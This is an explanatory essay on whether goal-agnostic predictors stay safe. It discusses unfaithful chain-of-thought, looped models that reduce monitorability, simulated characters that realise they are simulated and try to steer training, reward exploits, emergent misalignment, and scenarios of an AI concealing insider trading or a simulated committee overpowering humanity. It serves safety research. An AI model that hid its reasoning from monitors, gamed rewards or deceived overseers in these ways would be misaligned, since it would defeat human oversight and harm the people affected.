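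Researchers can test whether written reasoning reflects the computation by putting a hint in the prompt, then checking whether it changes the answer and whether the reasoning mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2025 in which models frequently followed such hints without mentioning them. Another test changes the order of multiple-choice options. According to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), models often change their answers when the order changes, then give logical-sounding reasons that don't mention the order. Reasoning models may do better. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than similar models without reasoning training, but the comparison used only hints that invite the model to agree with the user.

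A hint lets the model answer without working through the problem, so these tests cover the case that porby's first premise excludes. The premise has more support when the task is hard. 2025 work cited by *Legibility is Not Interpretability* found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to succeed. But on easier questions, according to a 2026 result, models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A reader therefore can't assume that every step in a page of sensible reasoning contributed to the answer.

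### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Other designs remove the written steps. A transformer normally turns its final internal vector, a long list of numbers, into a single token. Coconut, a method from Meta, instead feeds the vector back in as the next input. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that this is appealing because a vector can represent several possible next steps at once, while a written token commits the model to one.

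Each hidden step adds the depth of a whole pass. A hundred of them would increase the depth of the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters from 4,490 to roughly 449,000. How much this matters depends on whether people can read the intermediate states. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that DiffusionGemma, a Google model that refines a stretch of text over several rounds, has 28.6 times the depth of the corresponding ordinary model if people can't read its states between rounds, but only 1.1 times if they can.

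Training difficulties have limited such models. Most learn by compressing written reasoning. *SLPO* (2026) notes that the usual methods of training with rewards need a probability for each action, which a plain hidden vector doesn't provide.

A less extreme design reached a leading commercial model in September 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, reported that part of GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs a block of layers several times before it outputs a token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning readable, and that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models.

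The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that Astra seems to solve hard competition maths "entirely in its head" (Semafor, *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate*, 2026). OpenAI acknowledged a serious decline in how well people can monitor the model, but said the model still seems to have difficulty hiding the reasoning that complex tasks require (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). It is unclear how much the looping contributed. Companies have a strong reason to use more looping, because looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power in studies Kahn cites.

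## What happens when the predictor simulates an agent or is trained by reward?

Porby's contrast between a model that behaves like a murderer and one that behaves like the laws of physics depends on where the scheming happens. If it happens inside the model, even a single run is very risky, because a deceptive process may have crafted the output. If it happens only over many runs, no single step is deceptive, and the danger is that people won't notice where the steps lead.

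A powerful enough predictor might blur this distinction by simulating a whole schemer within one run. Suppose the schemer realises that it exists only inside a predictor and tries to affect the outside world by writing something that the person it simulates would not have written. Porby answers that the real person who wrote the training text was not inside a predictor, so a prediction based on "I am in a simulation" has a low loss only if it matches what someone outside a simulation would have written.

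The schemer also needs a clue that it is in a simulation. Any such clue is a flaw that makes the model's predictions worse, so further training should remove it. Porby expects a simulated agent's ability to deceive to be "a temporary blip during training", but only for kinds of input with plenty of training data.

### Characters who notice

Janus replied that GPT's characters do notice where they are. Janus made a hobby of getting them to realise it, which took surprisingly little selection among the model's continuations. It also happened more readily with larger models, although one would hope that better predictors leak fewer clues.

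*Janus' GPT Wrangling*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, explains how it happens. GPT-3 might write a Victorian story and then have a character take out a cell phone. The continuation has to fit some reason an author would have written that, and a dream or a simulation is a plausible one, so the characters begin to discuss whether their world is real. Sometimes the model gets stuck repeating a sentence. Its training data included discussions of GPT-2 doing the same thing, so it may break the loop by generating a comment that the text comes from a language model. The post's most impressive example, a Harry Potter story about magical books that write themselves, is less informative. The post calls it a "rigged demo" because Janus built it by repeatedly choosing among continuations.

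Porby conceded that a loop would be enough of a clue. This matters because a model in use continues its own output, including its mistakes, and those mistakes can take a story outside the range of inputs for which porby's argument holds.

A character's remark about the cell phone may still be an accurate prediction of how such a text would continue. But a character who knows it is in a simulation can use that knowledge when it plans. Janus was therefore pessimistic about safety plans that rely on powerful characters not noticing, and more pessimistic the longer a simulation runs without supervision.

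Porby also considered whether a character could use training to change the model. The character would have to choose outputs that would alter the model's behaviour on inputs nobody tests once the model was trained on them. Porby thought this might be possible for a character with access to the model's internal state and training program, but much harder without that access, and recommended withholding it. Training only on a fixed set of existing data would also help, though porby expected this to make the model somewhat less capable.

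### What reward adds

Reinforcement learning can change the model itself. If developers reward a predictor of chess games for winning, training creates the bias that porby's test is meant to detect. Continuing the prediction training alongside the reward might limit the damage, but porby compared the combination to adding a fancy feature to a secure communications protocol, where the addition looks fine until someone exploits it.

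To show how much freedom a distant reward leaves, porby's *FAQ* describes a simulated two-legged figure that gets 100 points if it ever passes a distant line and nothing otherwise. It could learn to walk, flop along like a fish, or use a software bug to launch itself sideways at Mach 7. Also scoring every movement on its likeness to human motion and its energy use rules out most of these behaviors.

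A single step of next-token training can also convey more information than a pass-or-fail reward. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, puts the upper bound for one step of pretraining at about 16 bits, which is what it takes to pick one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. A pass-or-fail reward conveys at most one bit, however many tokens the model wrote to get it. Developers could in principle choose rewards that reproduce the effect of next-token training, so porby objects mainly to the freedom that a distant reward leaves.

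Early experiments by OpenAI show how far a reward can move a model away from prediction. *Janus' GPT Wrangling* reports that a version of GPT-3 rewarded for positive sentiment steered everything towards wedding parties, once by inserting a section break and starting a new chapter at one. InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback, answered a request for a random number with 63 most of the time, while the older model's answers varied. Nobody had asked for either habit, and the preference for 63 also shows the limits of looking for bias as a way to detect goals, because it is a large bias with no apparent goal behind it.

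### Asking for a win instead of rewarding one

Porby preferred to put the desired outcome in the input. A decision transformer learns to predict recorded actions when the record also includes the outcome, such as a win or a score. To get good play, the user writes "win" in the input, and the model predicts the actions that follow. The model is still trained to predict, so by porby's argument it remains goal agnostic, even though the player it simulates wants to win.

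Janus pointed out that this makes the simulated player cautious. The model predicts what typically happens in games that end in a win, which need not be whatever makes a win most likely. Suppose that 99% of the recorded games use ordinary play, which wins half the time, and 1% use an exploit that always wins. By Bayes' rule,

P(exploit | win) = (0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5) ≈ 2%

A model conditioned on winning therefore uses the exploit about 2% of the time, while a maximizer always uses it. If the exploit involves cheating or breaking something, the conditioned model is much safer. But it also performs much worse than the maximizer. In this simple case, conditioning on a win raises the win rate only from 50.5% to 51%.

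The caution also shrinks as the request becomes more extreme. If the user asks for a win in ten moves and only the exploit can produce one, the model uses the exploit every time. If ordinary play wins that quickly once in a million games, the model still uses the exploit about 99.99% of the time. This protection is weakest for results that ordinary behaviour rarely achieves, which are presumably what people would want a very capable system for.

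Reinforcement learning can produce some of the same caution if developers add a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from the pretrained model's probabilities. The best policy then gives each option a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(expected reward / β), where β is the penalty's weight. In the same example, with a reward of 1 for a win, the exploit's share is 1.6% at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.1 and over 99% at β = 0.05. Janus still expected reinforcement learning to be more brittle, because the training process differs from conditioning even where the ideal results are similar.

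Porby didn't claim that decision transformers would be free of the usual failures. A simulated player can learn the wrong goal from its data. If the model also generates its own training data, it can get trapped in a loop. In Porby's example, a model that gets a high score for predicting correctly fills its training data with a nonsense phrase because the phrase is easy to predict. Such a model is useless but still has no goal about the world. Porby was more worried that self-generated data might lead a capable model to simulate deception persistently.

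### Measuring how close a behaviour is

The notes ask whether goal agnosticism is fragile, since a small push might turn a predictor into an agent. Porby, whose name is Ross Nordby, later developed a way to measure how much input it takes to produce a given behaviour. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, used "soft prompts", which are prompts made of adjustable numbers instead of words. Training changes only these numbers and leaves the model as it is. The conditional distance to a behaviour is the smallest number of soft tokens that brings the loss on a task down to a chosen threshold:

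C(M, D, T) = the smallest n for which L(M, D, n) ≤ T

Here M is the model, D the task's data, T the threshold and L the loss with n soft tokens. A behaviour that needs one soft token is natural to the model, but one that needs hundreds is unlikely to appear by chance. Because the tasks had no obvious thresholds, Nordby mostly looked for the point where extra tokens stopped helping.

The experiments used small models from the Pythia family. The table gives the loss for a model with 410 million parameters, except for chess, where the model has 160 million.

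| Task | No soft tokens | 1 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a one-token string | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat a nine-token string | 15.46 | 2.82 | 0.557 | 0.0023 |
| Find a path on a small grid | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
| Predict chess moves | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| Predict ordinary text | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Repeating one token takes almost no prompting. In chess, the model struggled to produce legal moves even with 1,024 soft tokens. The loss had reached 0.91 by then and was still falling slightly. Nordby suspects that the model had no real ability to play, so the prompt was assembling useful fragments, such as the format of a move.

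The last row checks for hidden goals. If a model held back its best predictions to serve some other purpose, a soft prompt might recover them. It recovered nothing here, as one would expect from models this small.

Another experiment tried to turn a chat model, TinyLlama, back into a plain predictor. Chat training had raised its loss on ordinary text by 0.0245 compared with the pretrained version. Giving both versions 64 soft tokens cut that gap by roughly two thirds, to 0.0087. The chat model kept some of its habits in dialogue, but its assistant became more willing to go along with questionable requests. Nordby takes this as evidence that fine-tuning is often shallow. That helps porby's case, because the predictor seems to survive underneath the assistant, but it also gives people less reason to rely on the assistant's good behaviour.

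These experiments show how the measurement works, but they don't settle whether predictors are fragile. The largest model had 1.1 billion parameters, most training runs stopped before the loss had levelled off, and no task involved deception or resistance to correction. If a soft prompt fails to elicit an ability, that also doesn't prove the model lacks it. Porby wanted to know how far a strong model is from becoming a deceptive agent, and only tests on much stronger models can measure that.

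### Trained assistants since 2023

In 2023, porby judged that fine-tuning had changed GPT-4 and Claude 2 only slightly. A pretrained model plays a helpful assistant when the prompt calls for one, and fine-tuning makes it play that role almost all the time. Porby expected the side effects of fine-tuning on unfamiliar inputs to look more like noise than like a goal.

In the *FAQ*, porby worried more about heavy reinforcement learning with distant rewards. This training usually fails on a model that starts from scratch, because the model almost never finds the reward. An already capable model finds it more often, but we don't know what goals it might pick up on the way. Porby guessed that such models would become useless before they became dangerous, but thought the gains in capability might tempt companies to push the training too far. Leading models now get far more reinforcement learning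 than the chatbots of 2023 did, so porby's reassuring judgement about those chatbots doesn't apply to them.

Fine-tuning can have broad effects even without a distant reward. For instance, models trained on examples of insecure code can start behaving badly on questions unrelated to programming, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that this happens because the new training erodes internal structures that earlier alignment training built.

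Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the bad behaviour is broad but uneven across questions. A model's internal response to a question before the narrow training helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. The training shifted the model's internal states in similar directions on training examples and test questions. Changing the learning schedule didn't clearly improve alignment in models that learned the narrow task equally well.

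This is hard to reconcile with side effects that look like noise. It fits better with porby's argument that broad data keep a predictor free of goals. The *FAQ* gives the example of a model trained only on chess moves, where nothing constrains its behaviour outside chess. Narrow fine-tuning creates a similar gap, and the result can be worse than porby expected even when the training method is ordinary prediction.

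In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, defend a view of trained assistants close to janus's. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, a user of an AI assistant is talking to something like a character in a story. The version posted for forum readers compares the language model to an actor or author. It notes that assistants often appear frustrated when they struggle with a task, though nobody explicitly trained them to, which makes sense if the character is built from descriptions of people.

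This view suggests a different explanation of emergent misalignment. A person who writes insecure code without saying so is more likely to be careless or malicious in other ways, so training on such code may select a worse character. On the erosion account, the training instead removes something that restrained the model. Both explanations could be partly right.

If the persona view is correct, porby's distinction between model and character survives fine-tuning, but it protects people less than it does with a base model. A base model simulates a different character for each prompt, so a dangerous one is rare. An assistant model simulates nearly the same character for everyone. If reward training gives that character a bad goal, the goal appears wherever the model is used, and it hardly matters to the user that the underlying network is still only predicting. Evidence that developers can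 select a character also doesn't show that the persona view holds after very heavy training on long tasks, which could create new goal-seeking behaviour as well as select among existing characters.

### Misuse, accidents and competition

Even if a predictor has no goals and never develops any, someone can still tell it to simulate a dangerous agent. Porby has no technical answer to this, and the *FAQ* says people should treat a strong goal-agnostic system as riskier than nuclear weapons. When a reader objected that such a system could never be safe if anyone could download and modify it, porby agreed that this would eventually mean handing everyone "end-the-world buttons".

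Accidents can happen without a malicious user. One reader imagined a system that sets off something vast and irreversible because it doesn't care enough about the consequences to work them out, a mistake that a careful agent with goals would avoid. Porby would blame the people who failed to turn the predictor into an agent that checks with them before it does anything drastic. Blaming them doesn't make the accident less likely, but porby also thinks a good predictor makes such an agent easier to build. Someone who asks for a recipe doesn't want a program that launches a new AI, and a model that predicts people well can infer this without being told.

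Competition could push developers away from such systems. A commenter on *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* argued that a harmless imitator could quickly become dangerous, because a model that can imitate a conversation can also imitate ten clever people planning together at 1,000 times human speed. With internet access and a way to improve its own software, this simulated committee might be able to defeat the rest of humanity. Porby agreed that a predictor without goals was necessary for this route to safety but not sufficient, and was not very hopeful about making it withstand a company that "takes off the safeties three weeks later".

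Porby accepts that a strong optimizer will outperform a system that optimizes less strongly if someone can give it the right goal, but argues that people mostly can't. An optimizer with a badly specified goal does something the user didn't want, which makes it a poor product as well as a dangerous one. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to choose systems that understand what people mean, so Porby doesn't think safety depends on companies acting against their own interests.

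A reader raised the example of a trading firm that rewards an AI for profit. If the AI learns to trade on inside information and hides it well, the firm gets the profit it wanted and other people are harmed. Porby answered that an effective agent with secret goals is a very specific thing to build, so developers who make mistakes will far more often get something obviously broken. These visible failures, together with legal liability, should make companies somewhat more cautious before a severe failure happens.

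This argument works better for random mistakes than for the trading firm. If hidden insider trading earns more profit, the reward steers training towards an agent that cheats and conceals it, even if nobody specifies such an agent by accident. Porby acknowledged that the argument doesn't guarantee safety and that a series of mistakes can produce bad behaviour.

In the *FAQ*, porby gave a rough 2023 estimate of about 70% that people can draw strongly superhuman and useful capability from some roughly goal-agnostic design without immediate disaster, and that the industry will naturally tend towards such designs, with both claims being true. In the comments, porby roughly estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 30% and attributed 75–80% of it to misuse. Misuse therefore accounts for 22 to 24 percentage points of the risk, and everything else, including a predictor that turns out to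 have goals, accounts for 6 to 8. Porby also said that a shift to training with sufficiently different dynamics could invalidate the whole argument, though this would be "a bit" of a surprise.
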